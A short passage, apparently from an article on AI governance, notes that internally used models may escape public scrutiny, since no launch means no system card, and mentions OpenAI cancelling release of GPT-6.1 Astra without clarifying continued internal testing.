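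The public might not know that the model existed. Without a launch, OpenAI wouldn't need to publish a system card, and the assessors might not have access to the model or permission to discuss it. California would receive a confidential summary of any assessment of catastrophic risk from internal use. Even when OpenAI publicly cancelled the release of GPT-6.1 Astra, it did not say whether it would keep testing the model internally, as ITPro's *OpenAI won't release next Astra model over safety worries* noted.
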